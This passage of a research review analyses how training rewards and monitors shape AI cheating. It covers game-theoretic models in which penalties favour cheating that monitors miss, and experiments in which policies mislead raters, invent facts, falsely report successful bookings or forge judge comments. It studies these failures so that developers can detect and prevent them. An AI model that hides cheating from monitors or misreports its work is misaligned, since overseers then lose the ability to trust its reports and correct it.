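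The paradox disappears if the auditor can't cut back on audits. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an organisation, such as a benefits agency, that commits in advance to auditing each type of claim with a certain probability. The paper proves that heavier penalties or cheaper audits can then only help the organisation, even if the claimants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for it. In the example above, a fixed audit rate of 30% would make misbehaviour unprofitable, because 0.3 × 2 is more than 0.5. With the heavier penalty, 15% would be enough. A training program can easily audit randomly chosen answers at a fixed rate, but the developers must keep paying for audits even after the audits stop finding anything.

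Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a false claim. Agarwal and colleagues also analyse audits that make mistakes, and find that the deterrent is proportional to the difference between the rate at which audits flag bad answers and the rate at which they flag good ones. That difference was 0.71 for Sanayei and colleagues' grader with the full log, so an equally accurate auditor would have to inspect at least 35% of answers in the example, instead of 25%. Their grader that saw only the reply flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, so penalties based on it would encourage misbehaviour at any audit rate.

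Agarwal and colleagues also propose combining a cheap auditor with a more reliable judge. The judge reviews everything the auditor flags and a random share of everything else, so it can still catch some of the solver's errors when the auditor flags nothing. The judge must still be more likely to penalise bad answers than good ones, and the penalty must be large enough. Developers can also use the random reviews to estimate the overall quality of the work, with the same kind of weighting that Moya and colleagues use for audits.

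### How a penalty can select for concealment

In the inspection game, the solver can only behave or misbehave. A policy in training might also learn to cheat in ways that its monitor rarely notices. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses this possibility with a model in which some tasks have no honest solution. The agent has four options:

- **Honest work** earns 1 on a solvable task, at a cost of *e*. On an unsolvable task, the agent gives up and earns nothing.
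- **Overt cheating** earns 1 on any task, at a cost of *k*. The monitor detects it with probability d_O.
- **Concealed cheating** also earns 1 but costs a further *c*. The monitor detects it with a lower probability, d_K.
- **A report that the task can't be solved** earns nothing unless the developers decide to pay for it.

The agent may not know whether a task is solvable, so it assigns a probability *w* to the task being unsolvable. Honest work is therefore worth (1 − *w*) × (1 − *e*) on average, while the value of cheating doesn't depend on *w*.

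Hochberg compares three responses to cheating. The developers can withhold the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, remove the reward for all cheating by repairing the flaw that makes it possible, or combine the penalty with a reward, *r*, for reporting that a task can't be solved. In the third case, they check a share, σ, of the reports and give no reward for those they find to be false.

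In Hochberg's main example, 30% of tasks are unsolvable, *e* is 0.05, *k* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.02. The monitor detects 90% of overt cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. When the developers pay for reports, *r* is 1 and σ is 20%. Hochberg chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data. They give the following average payoffs:

| Action | Before any change | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for cheating | Penalty plus paid reports |
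|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.95 × (1 − *w*) | 0.95 × (1 − *w*) | 0.95 × (1 − *w*) | 0.95 × (1 − *w*) |
| Overt cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0.2 × (1 − *w*) |

Before any change, overt cheating pays best on every task. With the penalty, it is worth 1 − d_O − *k*, and concealed cheating is worth 1 − d_K − *c* − *k*. Concealment therefore pays more than overt cheating whenever:

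d_O − d_K > *c*

The left side is the expected penalty that concealment avoids, and the right side is the loss it causes. In the example, the left side, 0.8, is far larger than the right side, 0.02.

On a task that the agent knows to be unsolvable, the alternative to cheating is giving up, which earns nothing. Concealed cheating stops paying there only if:

d_K > 1 − *c* − *k*

The monitor would have to detect more than 97% of concealed cheating, when it actually detects 10%.

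On other tasks, concealed cheating competes with honest work. It pays more when 1 − d_K − *c* − *k* is greater than (1 − *w*) × (1 − *e*). If u_K stands for the value of concealed cheating, the agent conceals whenever:

*w* > 1 − u_K / (1 − *e*)

In the example, this threshold is 1 − 0.87/0.95 = 0.084. The penalty restores honest work on tasks that the agent considers at least 92% likely to be solvable, but the agent cheats on the rest and conceals it. An agent that can always tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones cheats only on the unsolvable ones. If it can't tell them apart at all, it gives every task a 30% chance of being unsolvable, which is above the threshold, so it cheats on all of them.

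If the developers add a fine on top of the lost reward, concealed cheating becomes less valuable. Overt cheating loses even more value because the monitor detects it more often, so the gap between the two widens. In the example, the fine must be more than 8.7 times the reward before giving up is worth more than concealed cheating. This threshold rises to 17.4 times the reward if the monitor also flags 5% of honest episodes. If the monitor flags honest behaviour as often as it flags concealed cheating, no fine is large enough.

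Adding monitors helps if they fail independently. Three monitors that each detect 10% of concealed cheating would together detect 27%, and it would take 34 to exceed 97%. If the monitors share a blind spot that covers half of all concealed cheating, no number of them can detect more than 50%.

The penalty can appear to work for some time. Hochberg assumes that an action's share grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. When training starts, overt cheating makes up 18% of actions and concealed cheating 1%. On unsolvable tasks, concealed cheating overtakes overt cheating 5.0 units of training time after the developers introduce the penalty. If concealed cheating had started a tenth as common, this would have taken about 9 units. By the end, the monitor flags 3% of episodes, down from 29%, although the agent cheats on every unsolvable task.

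Removing the reward for cheating avoids this problem. Cheating then only lowers the agent's net reward, so the agent does better by working honestly on solvable tasks and giving up on unsolvable ones. Existing cheating declines slowly if it lowers the net reward only slightly. The reward also has to be removed for every way of cheating. Developers usually fix the flaws that their monitors reveal, and Hochberg notes that this may favour the cheating that monitors can't see.

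### What a report has to earn

When the agent knows a task is unsolvable, a report must earn more than concealed cheating, so *r* must exceed 0.87 in the example. This is the earlier rule that an admission must earn more than the chance of escaping detection, except that Hochberg also subtracts the costs of cheating and hiding it.

Payments can tempt the agent to report solvable tasks as unsolvable. If the agent knows that a task is solvable, a false report is worth *r* × (1 − σ) and honest work is worth 1 − *e*. Honest work pays more if:

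σ > 1 − (1 − *e*) / *r*

With *r* at 1, checking slightly more than 5% of reports is enough. On tasks where the agent is unsure, the effect of checking is less obvious, as Hochberg's formulas show for the same example:

| Share of reports checked | The agent works honestly if *w* is | It conceals cheating if *w* is | It reports the task as unsolvable if *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | never | any value |
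| 10% | below 4.8% | never | above 4.8% |
| 14% | below 8.4% | never | above 8.4% |
| 20% | below 8.4% | 8.4% to 35% | above 35% |
| 100% | below 8.4% | 8.4% to 87% | above 87% |

Checking more than 14% of reports increases concealment. An agent that reports a task it is unsure about may lose the payment if a check shows that the task was solvable. More checks make reporting riskier but don't affect the payoff of hidden cheating. The rate that just eliminates concealment is:

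σ = (*r* − u_K) / (*r* × (1 − w₁))

Here w₁ is the belief above which concealed cheating pays more than honest work, 8.4% in the example.

Even at this rate, the agent reports tasks as unsolvable when it considers them 90% likely to be solvable. Paid reports replace concealed cheating on those tasks, but they don't bring back honest work, which already has a lower expected reward than concealed cheating. To get honest work on more tasks, developers must reduce the expected reward for concealed cheating. If the monitor detected 50% of concealed cheating instead of 10%, the penalty alone would keep the agent working honestly up to a *w* of about 51%.

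If the developers can remove the reward for cheating, a much smaller reward for reports is enough. If they give 0.1 for a report and check 20% of reports, Hochberg's formulas imply that the agent works honestly until it is about 90% sure that the task is unsolvable. Paid reports therefore work best alongside a repaired grader that no longer rewards cheating.

### Testing whether cheating has stopped

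A falling number of flags can mean either that the agent has stopped cheating or that it now hides its cheating. Hochberg proposes a divergence test to distinguish the two. The developers run another monitor on the same episodes, and never use it for training or for choosing between versions of the model. If it detects concealed cheating with a higher probability, d′_K, the difference between the shares of episodes that the two monitors flag is:

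(d′_K − d_K) × the share of episodes with concealed cheating

In the example, the independent monitor detects 60% of concealed cheating. After the penalty, it flags 18% of all episodes and the training monitor flags 3%. The difference of 15 percentage points matches (0.6 − 0.1) × 0.3. If the agent had stopped cheating, the expected difference would be zero.

A fairly small sample can reveal a gap this large. The developers look at episodes that only one monitor flagged and test whether the independent monitor flagged more than half of them. Hochberg calculates that about 50 episodes give an 80% chance of detecting the concealment. If the independent monitor detects only 30% of concealed cheating, the test needs about 180 episodes.

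The test assumes that both monitors detect overt cheating at the same rate and wrongly flag honest episodes at the same rate. Suppose the agent never cheats, but the independent monitor flags 5% of episodes and the training monitor flags none. The developers would see a difference of 5 percentage points and might conclude that the agent is hiding something. They therefore need to measure both monitors' error rates on episodes where they already know whether the agent cheated.

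The agent may still be cheating when the difference is zero. An agent that learned to evade the training monitor may also evade the other monitor, and an agent that recognises when someone is checking could behave well only then. A real difference doesn't prove that the penalty caused the concealment, because the agent may have cheated in hard-to-detect ways before the penalty was introduced.

The model also predicts that the monitors will disagree only on tasks the agent isn't confident it can solve. Developers can check this by comparing groups of tasks, but they need a separate estimate of the agent's confidence.

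### Reports of confidence

Hochberg's agent can call a task unsolvable, but it can't say that it is 70% sure. This matters because the payoffs depend on its belief. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty has the same limitation.

Right-or-wrong grading gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers the score. Adam Kalai and co-authors prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the agent believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong grading, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs.

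They propose choosing a confidence threshold, *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. An agent whose answer has probability *p* of being right expects:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The expected score is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An agent that is 80% sure expects to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects to score 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1 and 9.

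The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), points out that giving a reward of *t* for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive. This resembles the reward for reports in Hochberg's model. If the developers have removed the reward for cheating, and if checks and the effort of working are negligible, an agent that receives *r* for reporting failure attempts a task only if its chance of success is greater than *r*.

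Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the scoring rule, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than a model that always abstained. So telling a model the rule doesn't ensure that it follows the best strategy. They didn't train the models on these scores.

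A single threshold reveals only whether the agent's confidence is above or below it. A proper scoring rule can elicit the exact probability, because it gives the highest average score to someone who states what they really believe. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add one such rule, the Brier score, to the usual reward for a correct answer. The model states an answer and a confidence, *s*, and receives:

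*v* − (*s* − *v*)²

Here *v* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, the average reward works out as:

*p*² − (*s* − *p*)²

The second term penalizes misstated confidence and is zero only when *s* equals *p*. An agent that is 70% sure expects a score of 0.49 if it says 70%, 0.45 if it says 50% and 0.40 if it claims to be certain. The first term, *p*², rewards the agent for choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Without the *v* in the formula, the agent could earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

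*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the same rule results from averaging over many thresholds. Suppose the agent states its confidence *s*, and the developers then draw a threshold at random between 0 and 1. If *s* is at or above the threshold, they grade the answer, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Otherwise, they treat it as an abstention and give a reward equal to the threshold. On average, a correct answer earns *s* + (1 − *s*²)/2 and a wrong one earns (1 − *s*²)/2. Doubling these amounts and subtracting 1 gives the rewards in the formula of Damani and colleagues. An agent that exaggerates its confidence gets its answer graded at thresholds where it would have earned more, on average, by abstaining.

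All these rules assume that the grader knows whether the answer is right. Suppose the grader notices only 30% of wrong answers and accepts the rest. If a noticed error loses 3 points and an unnoticed one earns 1, an error loses 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 points on average. The agent should then answer whenever it is more than 17% sure, not 75% as the developers intended. To restore the 75% threshold, they would have to raise the penalty to 12.3. At any penalty below 2.3, even an answer that the agent knows to be wrong would score higher on average than "I don't know."

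The Brier score has the same weakness. If an agent is 70% sure of its answer and has learned that the grader accepts 70% of wrong answers, it gets the best average reward by stating a confidence of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 91%. This is the probability that the grader will accept the answer, rather than the probability that the answer is correct.

### Designing rewards without knowing the detection rates

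Developers rarely know how much cheating their monitor misses, and they can't work it out from the monitor's flags. Some of Hochberg's conclusions hold without that information. If developers remove all reward for cheating, the agent no longer benefits from it at any detection rate. On tasks that the agent knows to be unsolvable, a full reward of 1 for a correct report is always enough to favour reporting over concealed cheating, which can never earn more than 1 − *c* − *k*. The minimum share of reports that developers must check to deter the agent from reporting tasks it knows to be solvable depends only on the reward for a report and the cost of honest work.

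The best checking rate for uncertain tasks depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor detects. Suppose the developers believe the monitor detects 10% and check 14% of reports, but it actually detects 50%. With the penalty alone, the agent would have worked honestly on any task with *w* below 51%, but with the paid reports it does so only when *w* is below 8.3%. The developers have therefore rewarded the agent for reporting on many tasks that it would otherwise have attempted.

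Detection rates also affect the size of an effective fine, the penalty for a wrong answer, and the reduced fine that Kaplow and Shavell would offer to offenders who come forward. Random audits could supply these rates if they reliably establish what happened, including in episodes the monitor didn't flag. Training may then change the rates, because a policy that learns new ways to cheat can become harder to detect.

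### Shared weights, slow learning and missing behaviour

Hochberg's equations treat each level of belief as having a separate policy. A real network uses the same weights for every task, so training on one kind of task affects behaviour on others. Hochberg simulated this with a small neural network and the same payoffs. In the equations, paid reports eventually replace concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks. But with shared weights, the network was still concealing cheating in 50 of 100 runs after 8,000 updates, compared with 4 of 100 when each kind of task had its own network. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, the network was still concealing cheating in all 50 runs.

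Hochberg's likely explanation is that most tasks are solvable, and on those a report earns less than honest work. Training on solvable tasks makes reports rarer on all tasks, including the unsolvable ones, where they would earn the most. By the time concealed cheating has become dominant, the network hardly ever produces a report that could be rewarded. Starting to reward reports before introducing the penalty prevented this in 98 of 100 runs. The order in which developers introduce rewards and penalties can therefore affect what a network learns, even when the final payoffs are identical.

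Rare behaviour also spreads more slowly in the simulations than in the equations. When concealed cheating started at 1% of actions, it took over unsolvable tasks after a median of 250 updates. At 0.1%, the median was 18,450 updates, and in 7 of 20 runs it still hadn't taken over after 20,000 updates. A penalty could therefore appear successful because the training run ended before concealment had time to spread.

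In the equations, an action that never occurs can't become more common, whether it is concealed cheating or an honest report. A reward therefore can't strengthen a report that the agent never makes. In actual training, however, changing the weights for one behaviour can produce another that wasn't there before. Hochberg warns that a penalty can in this way create behaviour that the monitor misses, as well as favour such behaviour where it already exists.

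In both the equations and the simulations, the agent can't change the detection probabilities. No experiment has measured the beliefs and costs that the thresholds depend on, and Hochberg's reanalysis of 266 published training runs doesn't test the thresholds either. The agent can report that a task is impossible, but it can't cheat and then admit it, so the model doesn't cover payments for confessions.

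## Training experiments with human raters and reward models

Training experiments can measure how much a grader misses, which researchers have to assume in a mathematical model. They train a policy on the grader's scores and then use an answer key, which the grader doesn't have, to check whether the work has improved or only looks better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with human raters, who judged a policy's work from before and after RLHF.

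### Raters with little time

One task used multiple-choice questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). The policy, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other task, a version of Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading policy with two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about reading passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

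After training, 35 raters had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the policy had produced the work.

| Reward used in training | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
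|---|---|---|
| Reading: verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Code: the two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

According to the paper's summary, the raters' false-positive rate rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for code. These figures are percentage points, from the first and last rows of the table. The researchers counted only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. The share of work that was correct barely changed, but the share that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

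The raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. Wrong programs from the original policy typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while some from the trained policy passed every test the rater wrote. The trained policy's wrong programs were also more complex and had fewer helper functions, which made them harder to read.

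In the reading task, the policy invented evidence both before and after training, but raters found the trained policy's inventions more convincing. One rater agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the policy had made up. Inventing evidence is misreporting, whereas the programming result shows only that training can hide faults in the work itself.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness. These policies gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. The increase in misleading work therefore came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

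### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these experiments and found that neither reward model for the reading task was given the story during the policy's training. Each received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, so it could assess only whether the argument sounded right.

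The policy didn't see much of the story either, because the code cut off each passage after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question, and found that 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples did not. A policy that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better for a guess. When the researchers repeated the original training, the resulting policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

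They then reran the reading experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. This time they gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, and had the policy reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original experiment.

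In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the story again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text explains why the original policy didn't learn to answer correctly. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done in the original run. This weakens their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, because changing the model and instructions was enough to stop the hacking.

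They didn't repeat the human study, and without new raters they couldn't tell whether a policy that is right 72% of the time makes its remaining errors more convincing. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, or the reading experiment with the other reward model, which produced the 24.1-point increase. They found that the code truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that raters found hard to read.

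Chandna and colleagues published a reply from the original team, which describes the flaws in the reward models as a deliberate part of the design. A judge without the story was meant to represent a person who has no time to check a long text. The team did not instruct the policy to deceive, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. They said popular training software often shortens texts, although leading laboratories may have enough computing power to avoid this. They still consider the deception unintended but accept that people can disagree about this.

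The critics object that the paper never mentions this choice. They add that judges in the earlier studies it drew on had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

Both sides agree that training on flawed feedback can reward misleading people, and the missing story is an extreme case of partial observability. Few people could read 3,700 words in three minutes, so the comparison with a hurried rater is reasonable. But a hurried rater can still look up a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a very large part of the relevant material is hidden from the grader, but not how often that happens in real training.

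### Reward models that can't check facts

A reward model can have a blind spot even when it sees the whole prompt and response. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies against reward models that couldn't look anything up. They built one reward model from Qwen and one from Llama, trained both on preferences from the same pool and matched their accuracy at 79.8% on new comparisons.

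They then asked the policies about roughly 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. An honest policy would say it couldn't verify them. They also asked 300 real factual questions.

| Policy | Reward model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left real questions unanswered | Answered real questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (before reinforcement learning) | 83% | 10% | 41% |
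| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | none (before reinforcement learning) | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty on answers generated before reinforcement learning. Inventing details was already common, and training against this reward model made it nearly universal. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to responses that looked diligent, such as an explanation of how to find the answer. Policies trained against it invented far less, but they stopped answering questions they had answered correctly before.

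The two reward models predicted preferences equally well, so their accuracy didn't indicate which problem each would cause. Wang and colleagues also tested whether policies would repeat a wrong answer that the user had suggested. Neither reward model penalised or rewarded this, and training didn't make it more common.

The effect can be larger when the reward depends only on whether someone is convinced. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a policy earned reward for shifting a listener's belief. With stubborn listeners, it fabricated about one claim per game at first and more than six after 100 training steps. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a wider shift after RLHF towards statements made without regard for truth, including "paltering" (misleading people with true statements), unverified claims and fabrications.

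### Training on users' reactions

Developers can also train models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which users provide for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds to produce more of what the simulated users liked.

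In one setting, a user asks for a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. As in the software installer example, this gives the policy an opportunity for deceptive inflation. Users tended to give bad ratings when the policy mentioned the error, and the policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or asked for more details as if it hadn't tried to book yet.

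No user could see the tool's output, so any of them could be misled about a booking. In a therapy setting, the researchers varied the share of users who would reward harmful advice. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the policy learned to encourage them in behaviour such as drug use while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target them when their descriptions didn't reveal that they were gullible.

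Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from standard safety datasets into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data, but the policy did better on standard safety tests. Developers who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was under control.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful responses before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the policy still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from falsely claiming success, but the policy tried to talk users out of booking instead. The booking result fits Hochberg's prediction that penalising the misconduct a monitor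 can see will favour misconduct that it can't.

The researchers also trained larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and again found more harmful behaviour after training. But they wrote the rules for how the simulated users reacted, and some of those rules were unrealistic, so the experiments don't show how often real users reward false reassurance. OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in 2025 does show that training on user feedback can also cause problems in a real product.

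### Ratings after the consequences are known

A user who believes a false flight booking confirmation may rate it highly, then discover at the airport that the booking doesn't exist. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore ask for the rating after showing the rater what happened next.

The main setting is an online shop where a chatbot knows the prices and features of three products and the customer has to ask about them. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. With immediate ratings, the chatbot benefits from claiming that one does, because the claim raises the customer's expectations. In the alternative method, a simulation predicts what the customer would buy and whether the product would meet their needs. The chatbot's claims can affect what the customer buys, but not whether the product meets their needs.

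Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons from a simulated customer, with either immediate or delayed ratings. They then recruited 200 people to use the chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on delayed ratings |
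|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those ratings couldn't have told which chatbot was misleading its customers.

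This is good evidence that people were better off with the second chatbot, but those people didn't provide the feedback that trained it. The facts in the shop are also simple, and the consequences are quick. A simulated outcome can reflect only the information the simulator has, so it wouldn't expose a failed test that an agent left out of its report unless the simulator had the test results.

Raters also don't see some consequences. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so if a false claim had put them off a suitable product, their second rating couldn't reflect that. Williams and colleagues' booking agent exploited a similar gap by talking users out of their trips.

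### Giving the judge a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest experiment from that year with a language model as the judge. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy to solve maths problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution without an answer key.

The policy soon learned to exploit the judge by writing comments made to look like the judge's own. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The reward kept rising while the solutions and the judge's verdicts both became less accurate.

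Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, played by the same policy with different instructions. The critic argued against each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The judge's accuracy stayed stable for much longer, and the policy no longer lost accuracy after its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key provided the reward. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

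The critic itself didn't become more honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. With no limit on how much it could write, it won almost every debate by writing more. A critic can therefore discourage one kind of misreport while its own reward encourages another.

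In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic improved verdicts on code and logic problems only if it recognised correct answers better than the judge did alone. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), targeted manipulation of the arguments influenced human judges' verdicts even within a debate.

A judge is also harder to fool if it solves the problem first. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this on school maths with a policy that had learned to fool its judge. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recalculate the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, the same requirement made the smallest judge less reliable.

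### Cause and size

Zhou also provides some of the clearest evidence that training on the judge's verdicts caused the judge to accept more wrong answers. This training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. In a control, Zhou kept the method and data the same but rewarded only answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose slightly, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy hardly changed.

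The size of the effect depends on how often the policy is wrong. The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, because those are the only ones a judge can accept by mistake. Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the policy from reasoning before it answered. With reasoning, accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points. Wen and colleagues' reading policy was also wrong about half the time, and most of its errors were unavoidable because it lacked the relevant text. Neither result can be used to estimate the effect for a policy that usually has the information it needs. Results can also vary between runs of the same setup. When Zhou trained a Gemma model five times, the judge's acceptance rate rose significantly in only three runs.

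The effect also depends on whether the grader's mistakes follow a pattern. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) carried out 814 training runs in which policies answered factual questions or said "I don't know." When a judge wrongly rewarded an answer, the policy mostly repeated the error on that question alone, and only 9% of this effect carried over to new questions.

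Mistakes about a whole category spread much further. Across 750 training questions, one strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B said "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before, none of which had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked that phrase, the model gave the right capital for 94% of them, which showed that the judge had trained it to deny knowledge it still had.

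To confirm the cause, they copied another set of verdicts and changed only the twelve about former states. When they accepted all twelve answers, the policy refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals it knew. When they rejected all twelve, it refused to name 90%. In both cases it said "I don't know" to 6% to 8% of all test questions, so a developer who tracked the overall rate would have missed the change.

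## Training experiments with unit tests and other automatic checkers

A test suite's mistakes are also systematic. A wrong program that passes once will pass every time, so training can reward the same error repeatedly. A correct fix that the policy copied from the internet also gets full reward.

### Wrong code that passes

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks for training coding agents. They gathered 1,854 different patches (sets of code changes) that a 9-billion-parameter model had written and that passed the tests. They classed 26.1% as wrong, meaning that two language models rejected the patch and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. Another 37.3% remained undetermined. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches classed as wrong. One agreed with 10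 of those classifications and the other with 12, so the 26.1% rate is approximate.

Tests also reject correct work. In one task, the tests relied on a private function that the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair without that function could fail. In a sample of tasks that the model failed in all eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct repairs, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. An agent that fixes the bug in such a task and truthfully says so can get the same score of zero as one that did nothing. These tasks resemble the unsolvable ones in Hochberg's model, where only cheating earns a reward.

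Other audits give very different rates, partly because they count different things:

- Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repair tasks. The new tests rejected 19.78% of patches that had passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.
- *Arctic-SWE* (2026) counts test suites instead of patches. A language model wrote wrong patches and alternative correct ones to probe each suite. It found that 30.0% of suites accepted a wrong patch and 17.6% rejected a correct one.
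- *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found only 4 wrong patches among 216 on short programs that already almost worked, a rate of 1.85%.

Weak tests don't necessarily teach a model to exploit them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger set, and closer inspection confirmed that 47.57% of these were wrong. But wrong programs that passed the original tests didn't become more common during 400 training steps, and the model already produced the same wrong outputs before training. On new tasks, the two groups' final scores were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

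The wrong programs in that experiment looked like sincere attempts, so a claim that they worked could be an honest mistake. The audit of SWE-Gym also found little harm from wrong solutions that passed the tests. Adding tests that caught a quarter of them made no detectable difference to the trained model's scores on other benchmarks. Repairing or replacing tasks whose tests rejected correct solutions raised its scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points, averaged over three runs.

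### Passing by finding the answer

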